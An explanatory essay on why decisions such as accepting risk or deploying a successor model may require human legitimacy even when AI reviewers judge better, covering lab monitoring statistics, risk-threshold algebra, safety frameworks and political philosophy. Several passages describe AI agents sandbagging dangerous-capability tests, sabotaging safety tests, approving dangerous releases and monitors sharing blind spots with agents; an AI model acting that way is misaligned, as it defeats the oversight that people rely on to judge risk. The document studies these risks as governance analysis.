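# Decisions about AI systems that require human judgment for legitimacy rather than accuracy

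## What is the claim, and what do AI reviewers already do?

Companies that develop advanced AI now use AI to do much of the work. Their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little guidance, write code, run experiments and check each other's output. An AI reviewer is an AI system that checks the work, actions or safety of another AI system, and a company may use several together. These reviewers may come to judge such work better than people can. One view of AI governance is that people should still make some decisions even then, because being right about a decision is different from having the right to make it. These decisions are how much risk to accept, whether to deploy a successor model (a new model that replaces or extends the present one) and how much autonomy to give an AI system, meaning the range of actions it may take without a person's approval.

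Suppose a company has trained a successor model. AI reviewers run the company's safety tests and report that the model passes. They estimate a one in ten thousand chance per year that somebody will use it to cause a major accident, and they attach their evidence. The company's own experts look for a mistake and find none. Somebody must still decide whether to deploy the model, because whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the model is good for, who benefits and who would be exposed to an accident.

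The claim runs in three steps:

1. Some decisions turn on values. Risk assessment, which is estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, deals in facts. Setting the acceptable risk, the level that a decision-maker chooses to permit, is a normative choice: it depends on what matters and how much, and not only on what is the case.
2. A decision that imposes risk on others needs a decision-maker with the right to impose it. That right is legitimacy. Accuracy, by contrast, is how well a judgment matches the facts.
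3. So AI systems may inform such decisions, but people must make them. People must also answer for them, which means giving reasons and bearing consequences if the reasons fail.

The two premises above are not enough to establish the conclusion. Someone could accept both and still hold that an AI system might acquire the right to decide, for instance because a public voted to grant it. The argument therefore also assumes that AI systems have no such right and that some people do. Theories of legitimacy, which disagree about where the right comes from, have to justify these assumptions. Opinion surveys cannot justify them, because they measure perceived legitimacy, which is whether people regard a decision-maker as entitled to decide, and people can be wrong about that.

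A company could let AI systems do all of its coding, testing and checking and still satisfy the claim. One of the main disputes about the claim is whether people may also delegate the decisions themselves, giving an AI system authority to decide within stated limits.

### A test for any human check

People who want a human involved in decisions about AI systems often conflate two reasons. The first, accuracy, is that a person can catch errors when AI reviewers are wrong or misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. The second, legitimacy, is that the decision belongs to people, even if AI reviewers would get it right more often.

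To tell which reason supports a check, suppose everyone knew that AI reviewers did it more reliably than any person, and that the reviewers were not misaligned. If there would then be no reason to keep the person, accuracy was the only reason for having one.

An engineer has to approve even a routine code change, such as a fix to a script that tidies log files, because it might contain a bug. If an AI reviewer found every bug the engineer would have found, and others too, the engineer's approval would only add delay. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes before they merge into the company's shared codebase. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on its claude.ai site and found that such a review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them, all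 of which its engineers had missed. This is a good argument for adding the AI reviewer but a weaker one for removing the engineer, because the exercise did not count the bugs that engineers catch and Claude misses. Better data could settle both arguments, since both are about bugs.

A harder case is a disputed test result, where two AI reviewers disagree about whether a model deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Accuracy is currently a strong reason not to let them settle it. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that standard alignment tests recently failed to tell ordinary production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned, and they warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. If those problems were solved, the most reliable reviewer should decide whether the model held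 back, because that is a question of fact. But part of the dispute may remain however reliable the reviewer is. If the evidence is mixed and better evidence would take months, someone still has to choose how much certainty is enough, and people outside the company bear the consequences of a mistake.

Both reasons apply to the launch decision at first. The safety report may be wrong, so a person should question it. Once everyone can trust the report, a person no longer needs to question it, but the one-in-ten-thousand chance remains, and the people who would live with it had no say. On the view under discussion, a person still has to make the decision, even though the AI would make no factual mistake.

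The test separates legitimacy reasons from accuracy reasons, but it does not show that a legitimacy reason is a good one. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter will reply that a better decision-maker is preferable for launch decisions as well as for log files. That reply denies the second step of the claim and needs a separate answer. The test does show how long each kind of reason lasts. If a company defends human approval only because its AI makes mistakes, it loses that defence once the AI makes fewer mistakes than its staff.

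### Work, review and decision in late 2026

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, divide AI development into work, review and decision-making. Work includes writing research code and preparing training data. Review means watching AI agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of what they produce. Decision-making consists of direction-setting, which means choosing research questions and experiments, and authorization, which means approving go/no-go decisions. A go/no-go decision is one that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if it were wrong, such as starting a costly training run, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of AI agents. Another example is internal deployment, which means using a model inside the company that made it, often before any public release. The legitimacy claim mainly concerns authorization.

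Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic was merging in November 2026, according to a company announcement that Pistillo and colleagues cite. The company's figure for May was more than 80%, and before February 2025 it was in the low single digits. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and says the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa takes the AI-written code as a sign of a helpful tool and nothing more dramatic. The percentages also don't show who decided what the code should do, since an AI system could write every line of a program while people made all of those decisions.

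The share of research that AI leads is a more relevant measure. Anthropic reported it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The research group Epoch AI devised the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines AL4, "leads", as the level at which AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% and was fully autonomous in none of the work measured.

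IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then studied how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude judge assigned the levels. An AI reviewer therefore produced the best-known figure for how much work AI does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

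OpenAI measures how often agents complete research tasks without human intervention. Its *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. These success rates can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%, which is a share of all the work sampled. They also vary by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Work that looks finished can still need substantial human correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

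OpenAI also logs 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) explains that an agent-workday is eight hours of continuous AI work. The unit measures effort, so it includes any time agents spend on dead ends.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to sensitive internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on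 its own.

AI systems now do much of the review as well. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One monitor screens every action before it happens, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. AI monitors also do most of the checking at OpenAI, where the Auto-review system vets agents' actions without a person standing by.

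Pistillo and colleagues turn these reports into a percentage. Anthropic's flags amount to one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the agents must produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week. Fifty transcripts are therefore between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of the weekly total. For OpenAI, they infer from a March 2026 company report that monitors escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of the internal coding agents' sessions. Their headline figure, that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity, is a cautious upper bound for both companies.

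That number covers only dedicated safety review, the last stage after the monitors, and leaves out engineers who read agents' code as part of their ordinary work. If the monitors are reliable enough, fifty transcripts a week might be enough, so the worry here is about accuracy. But nobody outside the companies can tell whether the monitors and human reviewers are reliable enough. Apollo Research has planted failures in agents' records to measure what monitors at both companies miss. Neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

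Decisions have shifted to AI less than other work has. Senior people and bodies named in company policies (responsible scaling officers, chief scientists, chief executives, and safety and security committees) still make the go/no-go decisions, and each company has its own launch procedure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's September account of its research, people likewise set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. It is a separate question whether these people form their own judgments or only rubber-stamp what an AI system has proposed.

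In the summary of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo and colleagues interpret the 26% figure more alarmingly, as meaning that safety assessments and deployment decisions are increasingly passing to AI agents. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because "leads" by definition includes a person who supervises, and the body of the paper describes consequential go/no-go decisions as under human control. The early signs of change that they list concern direction-setting, and none is a launch that an AI system approved. In one Anthropic project, for example, agents designed every experiment in a study of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

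They have stronger evidence for the pressure to delegate decisions to AI. A process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, and as AI speeds up the rest, that stage is increasingly a person. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. The companies have promised little to counter this pressure. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it remains unclear which decisions the companies would reserve for humans however capable AI became. In its November 2026 stock-market filing, Anthropic says it is considering human approval of "certain decisions" as AI takes on more of its research, but it doesn't name them. The Apollo researchers want companies to publish a list of decisions they will not delegate.

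Their case for such a list rests almost entirely on accuracy. A misaligned agent could sabotage safety tests, pass its flaws on to its successor or approve a dangerous release. These concerns are serious now, but they would no longer apply if developers learned to build agents they could trust. The human advantage in research judgment may not last either. Anthropic selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong track and asked Claude models to suggest the next step. A Claude judge preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model in April 2026. Because the choice of moments put the researchers at a disadvantage, the increase matters more than the percentages themselves. The Apollo paper also remarks that companies take the risks while the consequences may fall on the public,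 which would still be true if agents became both trustworthy and wise.

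## Why can evidence alone not settle how much risk is acceptable?

Simple algebra shows how far evidence about a model's risk can settle a launch decision and where a value judgment is needed.

### One rule, two answers

Let p be the probability that deploying a model leads to a disaster, L the loss if it does, and B the benefit if it does not. Not deploying counts as zero. The expected value of deployment, meaning the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

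(1 − p)B − pL

This is above zero when B is greater than p(B + L), so deployment is worthwhile when p is below B/(B + L). AI reviewers can estimate p, but the threshold B/(B + L) depends only on how large the loss is relative to the benefit.

Suppose Ruth and Omar have to approve a launch. Both accept the reviewers' estimate that p is 0.1%. They also agree on the facts of each outcome, such as how many people the disaster would kill and how much the model would otherwise speed up medical research. Ruth counts the loss as 500 times the benefit. Her limit is 1/501, or about 0.2%, so she votes to deploy. Omar counts the loss as 5,000 times the benefit. His limit is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%, so he votes to refuse. Here is the expected value for each of them at three probabilities, in multiples of the benefit:

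| Probability of disaster | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +0.95 (deploy) | +0.5 (deploy) |
| 0.1% | +0.5 (deploy) | −4 (refuse) |
| 0.5% | −1.5 (refuse) | −24 (refuse) |

Better evidence would end Omar and Ruth's disagreement only if it showed that p was below 0.02% or above 0.2%. Omar would change his vote if new tests showed that p was 0.01%, and Ruth would change hers if they showed it was 0.5%. But if a hundred more tests confirmed that p was 0.1%, neither would have a reason to change their vote.

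In practice, part of such a disagreement is factual. Omar might expect more deaths than Ruth does, or doubt that the medical research will achieve much, and better forecasts would then bring their limits closer together. The example leaves out those differences to isolate the question of how much a death counts against a faster cure. Even if that question has a correct answer, the estimate of p doesn't contain it.

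Sometimes a new option helps more than new evidence. Suppose the company could spend three months adding safeguards, which would reduce the benefit by a tenth and cut p from 0.1% to 0.01%. The expected value would rise from 0.5 to 0.85 for Ruth and from −4 to 0.4 for Omar. Both would prefer this to launching now or not launching at all, so they could agree on it without resolving their disagreement. *Acceptable Risk* (1981), by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, argues that people accept options, not risks, so a risk worth taking when nothing better is available may not be worth taking once a safer alternative exists. If this is right, no single level of risk can be acceptable in every decision.

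### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, discussed this problem in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which explained how it judged nuclear risks. The report gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people who live near it while people further away share the benefits. An AI model could divide gains and losses in the same way if its maker and customers benefited and an accident harmed people who had never used it.

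Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on whether people consented to it. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer the public's values from its behaviour. He compared death rates across activities and concluded that people accept risks roughly a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. If so, a model's users might accept a risk that bystanders would reject. But Starr's method shows only what people have put up with, and Fischhoff and colleagues objected that people may not have known the risk or may have had no alternative.

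Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, since one objector could then stop all road traffic. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson instead proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, but nearly everyone gains from roads. A company that relied on this test would have to show what the people it endangers gain in return, even if the total benefit is large.

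The rule also treats a disaster that kills a thousand people as no worse than a thousand separate deaths, unless someone chooses to set L higher, as some regulators do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a Dutch nuclear limit under which an accident that kills ten people may have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 a year, and one that kills a hundred at most 1 in 10 million. The probability must therefore be a hundred times lower for ten times as many deaths, whereas a limit based only on expected deaths would make it ten times lower.

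Irreversibility raises a similar problem. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Ruth and Omar could allow for this by raising L, or by giving more weight to harm to people who never consented. They could still use the formula, but it would contain more value judgments. A cap on the danger to any one person is harder to fit into the formula, because such a cap is meant to hold no matter how much other people gain.

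Finally, p is uncertain. If the reviewers' best estimate is 0.1% but the true figure could be from 0.01% to 1%, Ruth would deploy on the best estimate and refuse on the worst. A strict follower of the rule would average over the possibilities. A more cautious person would use a figure near the top of the range. Koessler and colleagues treat this as a choice between two errors, blocking a model that was safe enough and releasing one that was not. They recommend a larger safety margin when the harm is more serious and harder to undo. Value judgments can also affect the estimate of p before anyone compares it with a limit.

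### Nuclear power and aviation

Other industries have had to choose limits anyway. HSE published its nuclear figures after a public inquiry recommended guidelines on tolerable risk, and revised them in 1992. It distinguished tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it and want it reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it much as it is.

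HSE found that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. It then reasoned that members of the public should face at most a tenth of that risk, or 1 in 10,000 a year, from any large industrial plant. This limit happened to match the average chance of dying in a traffic accident. HSE also suggested that a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 a year was broadly acceptable, because it was about the same as the risk of electrocution at home and did not usually change anyone's behaviour.

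The death rates in this reasoning are facts, but HSE chose the factor of ten and could have chosen five or fifty without getting any statistic wrong. The 1992 revision also added a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations, following a proposal from the inquiry into a planned station at Hinkley Point. HSE adopted it partly because new stations could broadly achieve it, so engineering progress also influenced the standard.

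These figures are limits on one person's chance of dying, whereas the one in ten thousand in the launch example is the chance of a major accident. A company therefore couldn't justify the launch by pointing out that the two numbers are the same.

Between the two bounds, British law requires operators to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE says the courts have given little guidance on what that means. In the leading case, Edwards v. National Coal Board, the Court of Appeal held that operators must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it. They may generally stop when a further precaution's cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, but what counts as grossly disproportionate is again a value judgment. This rule resembles the option that Ruth and Omar both preferred, since it makes operators look for cheap safeguards before anyone debates whether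 the remaining risk is worth taking.

The British system therefore weighs costs and benefits for risks below the upper bound, but an operator can't defend a risk above it by citing the benefits. Someone who cares mainly about total welfare and someone who cares mainly about protecting individuals could both support this system, for different reasons.

Aviation has a more precise limit. In the United States, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the Federal Aviation Administration sets this limit, not the manufacturers. A manufacturer's engineers have to show that a design meets it.

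Koessler and colleagues found that regulators generally set limits on acceptable risk by looking at the risks people already take, copying another industry or country, or carrying out a cost-benefit analysis. Most seem to have copied their limits. Many use the same limit of one in a million a year for the death of an individual, but they agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, a 100,000-fold difference.

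Different values don't explain all of that spread. The limits cover different activities, from transporting dangerous substances to running tunnels, and the benefits and the cost of precautions differ too. Still, the spread is a reason to doubt that AI companies could simply borrow one of these limits. It is also not obvious how to calculate a new one. Shipping regulators took the ratio of benefit to deaths in aviation and applied it to ships, using company revenue to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues note that this would work badly for AI, because revenue may not capture the value of something like a basic scientific discovery.

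### Capability thresholds and the EU Code

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without enough precautions. They could define these thresholds by level of risk, model capabilities or other measures. Most have used capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger specific safeguards or a halt. For example, OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

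Companies have a good practical reason for this choice. They can test whether a model completes a hacking task, but they have few past disasters from which to estimate how often such a model would cause one. Companies also know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies state how much risk they would accept, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds.

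Companies have largely not defined how much risk is acceptable. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks and found that the field lacked clear methods for defining acceptable risk or linking capabilities to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies define the maximum risk they will accept. Frameworks also differ in how much room they leave between a model's test results and the threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

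A company that sets a capability threshold takes a position on acceptable risk. If it will release a model below the threshold without extra safeguards, it has accepted whatever risk that model carries. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that capability thresholds can contain an unstated tolerance for risk. Their wording often conceals it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the thresholds for cyberattacks. Amazon's refers to "material uplift" for an attacker, Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift" and Google's to "sufficient uplift". A test can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but someone has to decide how much help is material. The start-up Magic has a more specific threshold, which includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs,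 but no test shows why the factor should be ten.

If a company leaves the accepted risk unstated, Ruth and Omar might agree to add safeguards once a model can do a certain kind of hacking, even though they would never agree on a probability. But nobody outside the company can then tell whose view the threshold reflects. Companies use capability thresholds because risk is hard to estimate, but the thresholds don't resolve the disagreement about values.

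The EU's Code of Practice makes some of this explicit. Companies can choose to sign the Code as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. It commits signatories to write down criteria for accepting each serious risk and to explain why those criteria keep the risk acceptable. The criteria are normally measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Companies can choose whether to add estimates of risk.

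Signatories must also include a safety margin that allows for improvements to the model after testing, capabilities the tests missed, and ways people may get around the safeguards. If a company finds the risks unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and reassess the risks before proceeding. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave out the safety margins.

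The Code gives no figure for acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies set their own standard, but they have to do so before the launch decision and can't loosen it when a launch is at stake. This protects against one kind of self-deception, in which a company learns how risky its model is and then decides that this much risk is acceptable. Omar's company and Ruth's company could still both comply, and one would refuse a model that the other released, because the Code doesn't make companies adopt the same values.

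### Anthropic's change of standard

So far, we have applied the rule assuming that nothing bad happens if a company doesn't deploy its model. That assumption is wrong if competitors are about to deploy similar models. Many companies now consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists.

Suppose the disaster has probability q if the company stays out and total probability p if it deploys. Staying out now has an expected value of −qL instead of zero, so deployment is better when p is below (B + qL)/(B + L). If competitors' models already create a 0.1% chance of disaster, Omar's limit for the total rises from about 0.02% to about 0.12%. His values haven't changed, and he still lets the company add only about 0.02 percentage points, but he would now approve a launch that leaves the total risk at six times his earlier limit.

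If the company uses all of that allowance, the total becomes 0.12%. A second company that reasons as Omar does can then raise it to 0.14%, and a third to 0.16%. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this pattern, which they call a "boiling frog" dynamic. The problem is worse when companies choose different baselines. Some compare a new model with unaided humans, some with their own previous model, and others with competitors' models. Koessler and colleagues add that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

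Marginal reasoning can also be right. If an attacker could get exactly the same help from a model that is already public, then p equals q, and withholding a second model protects nobody. But a company has an interest in believing it is in this situation.

Anthropic made marginal risk much more prominent in its policy in February 2026. It had previously described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The quotation comes from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The commitment concerned absolute risk, which is the risk from Anthropic's own models regardless of what other companies did. It implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough.

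Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that implied promise. The company now focused on the risk to the whole AI ecosystem and promised to explain regularly whether it believed the benefits of its models justified the risks. It would still delay a highly capable model if it was clearly ahead of its competitors and lacked a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk. It would also delay if all its relevant competitors could make such an argument and it could not match their safety. It made no general promise to stop in other situations, but it did promise to acknowledge when its models posed significant risks in absolute terms, even if they added little to the total risk.

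Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change, all of them factual. First, its tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards planned for later models, such as security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

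These facts don't justify the new standard by themselves. The old promise implied that a company should pause if it can't build the safeguards it considers necessary. The new fact is a reason to continue only for someone who thinks pausing would be worse. Ambiguous test results aren't a reason to continue either, and Anthropic had responded to them by adding safeguards as a precaution.

An argument about competition connects the facts to the policy. Anthropic reasoned that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Part of this argument is a prediction, and Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation had not yet arisen. Better evidence could show whether the prediction is right. Williams and Freund mention the counterargument that a pause would have been a credible signal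 of danger and might have prompted others to act.

The rest of the argument is a value judgment that a company should evaluate its actions by the total risk to the world rather than the risk it imposes itself. Someone who thinks it wrong to endanger people without their consent, even if a competitor would do so anyway, could accept all of Anthropic's predictions and still reject its conclusion.

Earlier versions of the policy already reflected part of that value judgment. The original 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, if a reckless competitor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, the starting point changed in 2026. Anthropic had previously begun with strict safeguards that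 it could relax if others were lax, but now it began with weaker commitments that it would strengthen if others did the same or if it had a clear lead. New facts about politics and testing prompted the change, but they led to this particular policy because Anthropic already gave weight to what its competitors did.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but later saw it more favourably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

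Anthropic's update removed radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyber operations from the risks the policy covers, and the policy doesn't explain why. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may now think these are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which would be a factual reason. But the text would be the same if the company had instead decided that smaller disasters mattered less, so outsiders can't tell whether this change came from a new view of the facts or a change in values.

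### Could the decision become mechanical?

One could argue that people need to make the value judgment only once. They could set a risk limit, and AI reviewers could then estimate each new model's risk and compare it with the limit. Aircraft certification already works somewhat like this, since nobody reconsiders the one-in-a-billion figure for every new plane.

Jackson and colleagues want AI thresholds to be quantitative for similar reasons. They propose estimating risk with Bayesian networks, which are maps of linked probabilities that researchers update with new evidence. To study phishing, for instance, researchers could separately estimate how convincing a model's messages are, how well it chooses targets and how many more attacks it makes possible, then combine the results. Koessler and colleagues see another advantage in a company setting limits beforehand, because this makes it harder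 to rationalise a risk after the fact.

A mechanical decision would need several things that AI companies don't yet have, most obviously reliable estimates. If the limit is 0.1% and the true risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, a company can't tell whether the risk is under the limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore think that risk limits should, for now, inform decisions rather than determine them. A strict limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. The researchers suggest using outside assessors, or having different people estimate separate steps of an attack so that no one person controls the result.

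People would also have to define what the limit covers. American nuclear regulators count the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. An AI model has no such boundary, because someone could use it to attack a target anywhere. People would have to choose a period too, since a limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that took three years to build. And they would have to keep the baseline fixed, or companies could repeatedly meet the same limit on added risk while the total risk rose.

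Different risks also have to be combined. A model might slightly raise the chance of a biological attack, greatly increase fraud and reduce deaths from disease. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies mostly judge risks one at a time in their frameworks, and often don't explain how to add them up or whether one unacceptable risk is enough to rule out a model. A machine could apply any formula for combining risks, but the formula would have to include a figure for how many frauds are as bad as one death.

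A fixed limit also assumes a fixed benefit. In the rule, the limit is B/(B + L), so it rises with the model's expected benefit. A limit that suited a slightly better chatbot would be too strict for a model that could cure malaria, if the possible disaster was the same. Either people would have to set a different limit for each kind of model, or the reviewers would have to judge the benefits too, using weights that people had given them.

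These conditions could all be met, and better AI reviewers would help most with the estimates. If they were met, evidence could settle most decisions about individual launches, and the reply would be largely right about those. People would still have to choose the limit and the weights, and reconsider them when a model brought a kind of harm or benefit they hadn't foreseen.

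## Why should people decide if an AI would choose better?

An AI system might become better than people at both estimating risks and choosing risk limits. Suppose it has no stake in any launch, can answer every objection people raise, and has a long record in which people who overruled it usually came to regret it. If people wrongly released three dangerous models in every thousand and the AI would have released only one, a rule that people must decide would lead to two extra dangerous releases per thousand. Anyone who defends the rule has to explain to the people harmed by those releases why it was worth having.

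### The case for letting the AI decide

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority justifies subjecting one person's will to another's by serving the people it directs. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out the two main conditions. The normal justification thesis requires that people act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by working things out for themselves. The independence condition requires that acting well on the matter be more important than deciding for oneself. In Placani's example, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about toys but wants a well-run club has good reason to obey, because the board is better placed to judge what the marina needs.

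Raz distinguished authority from advice. People weigh advice alongside their other reasons, whereas a legitimate directive replaces the reasons that the authority has already weighed. AI reviewers currently give advice. If an AI had authority in Raz's sense, an executive who disagreed with its launch decision would still be bound by it, as a litigant is bound by a judge's ruling.

Some philosophers apply a similar standard to governments. Richard Arneson argues in *Debate* (2003) that democracy is legitimate, when it is, because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. Fabienne Peter explains in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* that, on such theories, political equality matters only as far as it contributes to good outcomes. Jason Brennan goes further in *Against Democracy* (2016), comparing ignorant voters to a jury that convicts a defendant without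 looking at the evidence. He argues that just as the defendant has a right to a competent jury, everyone who lives under a government has a right to competent decisions, even if that means giving some citizens less power.

Some writers on medical AI already reason this way. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes their argument that if a system diagnoses more accurately than doctors but nobody can explain its outputs, a hospital that insists on explanations will miss diseases the system would have found.

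The arguments of Raz, Arneson and Brennan are easy to extend to rule by AI, though none of the three was defending it. People who live with the risk of an AI disaster have as much interest in a competent decision as a defendant does. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes a superintelligent ruler as the logical extreme of the case for epistocracy, or rule by those who know most.

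Arneson's standard applies to an arrangement over time rather than to a single decision, so it supports AI less than it may seem to. Letting an AI decide could improve every launch decision and still be the worse arrangement if people gradually lost the ability to notice its mistakes. But this reason for having people decide is about accuracy, and it would no longer apply if the AI stayed reliable.

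### How would people know that it chose better?

Raz's account also requires people to be able to know that an authority is legitimate. An AI's value judgments are harder to check than its factual predictions, which people can compare with what happens. If an AI approves a launch with a 0.1% risk of disaster, it has chosen well by Ruth's standard and badly by Omar's, because he gives a disaster ten times as much weight as she does. A hundred launches without a disaster wouldn't settle whether the AI chose well, since both expected about one disaster in a thousand. Placani raises a related difficulty for Raz's account in general: people can't always tell whether an authority has helped them conform better to reason, because what reason requires can be vague.

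People can partly check in hindsight whether an AI understands their values. If Omar repeatedly overruled the AI and later decided, by his own standards, that he had been too cautious, he would have some evidence that it understood those standards better than he did. The evidence would be stronger if Ruth and other people with different values had the same experience. An AI could therefore earn trust on values, but it would have to do so separately from earning trust on facts, and the test would be what people themselves came to think.

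The independence condition protects human decisions about a launch only if groups, as well as individuals, have an interest in deciding for themselves. The condition clearly applies to personal choices such as marriage. Choosing one's own spouse matters more than choosing the best possible one, so even a perfect matchmaker has no authority over marriages. A launch isn't a personal choice of this kind. Someone who lives near a possible target of an AI-assisted attack doesn't get to decide about the launch, whether an executive or an AI makes the decision.

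Another possibility is that the decision-maker has to act for the right reasons. In an example Scott Hershovitz discusses in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Aaron visits his grandmother in hospital only because he hopes to run into a woman he has a crush on. He does what he has reason to do, but his visit doesn't show his grandmother proper respect. An executive who approved the right launches merely to please investors would similarly fail the people at risk. But an executive who followed the AI because it protected those people better would be acting out of concern for them. Respect for the people at risk therefore doesn't rule out obeying an AI, and may even favour it.

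### Being right and being the boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that being right about what others should do doesn't make someone their boss. He calls the opposite view the expert/boss fallacy. A traffic engineer may know the safest speed limit for every street in a town, but that doesn't entitle her to put up her own signs and fine drivers who ignore them. Drivers might well be safer if they obeyed her, so she could pass Raz's first test. Raz accepted that his two conditions aren't always enough for legitimacy, and they don't seem to be enough here.

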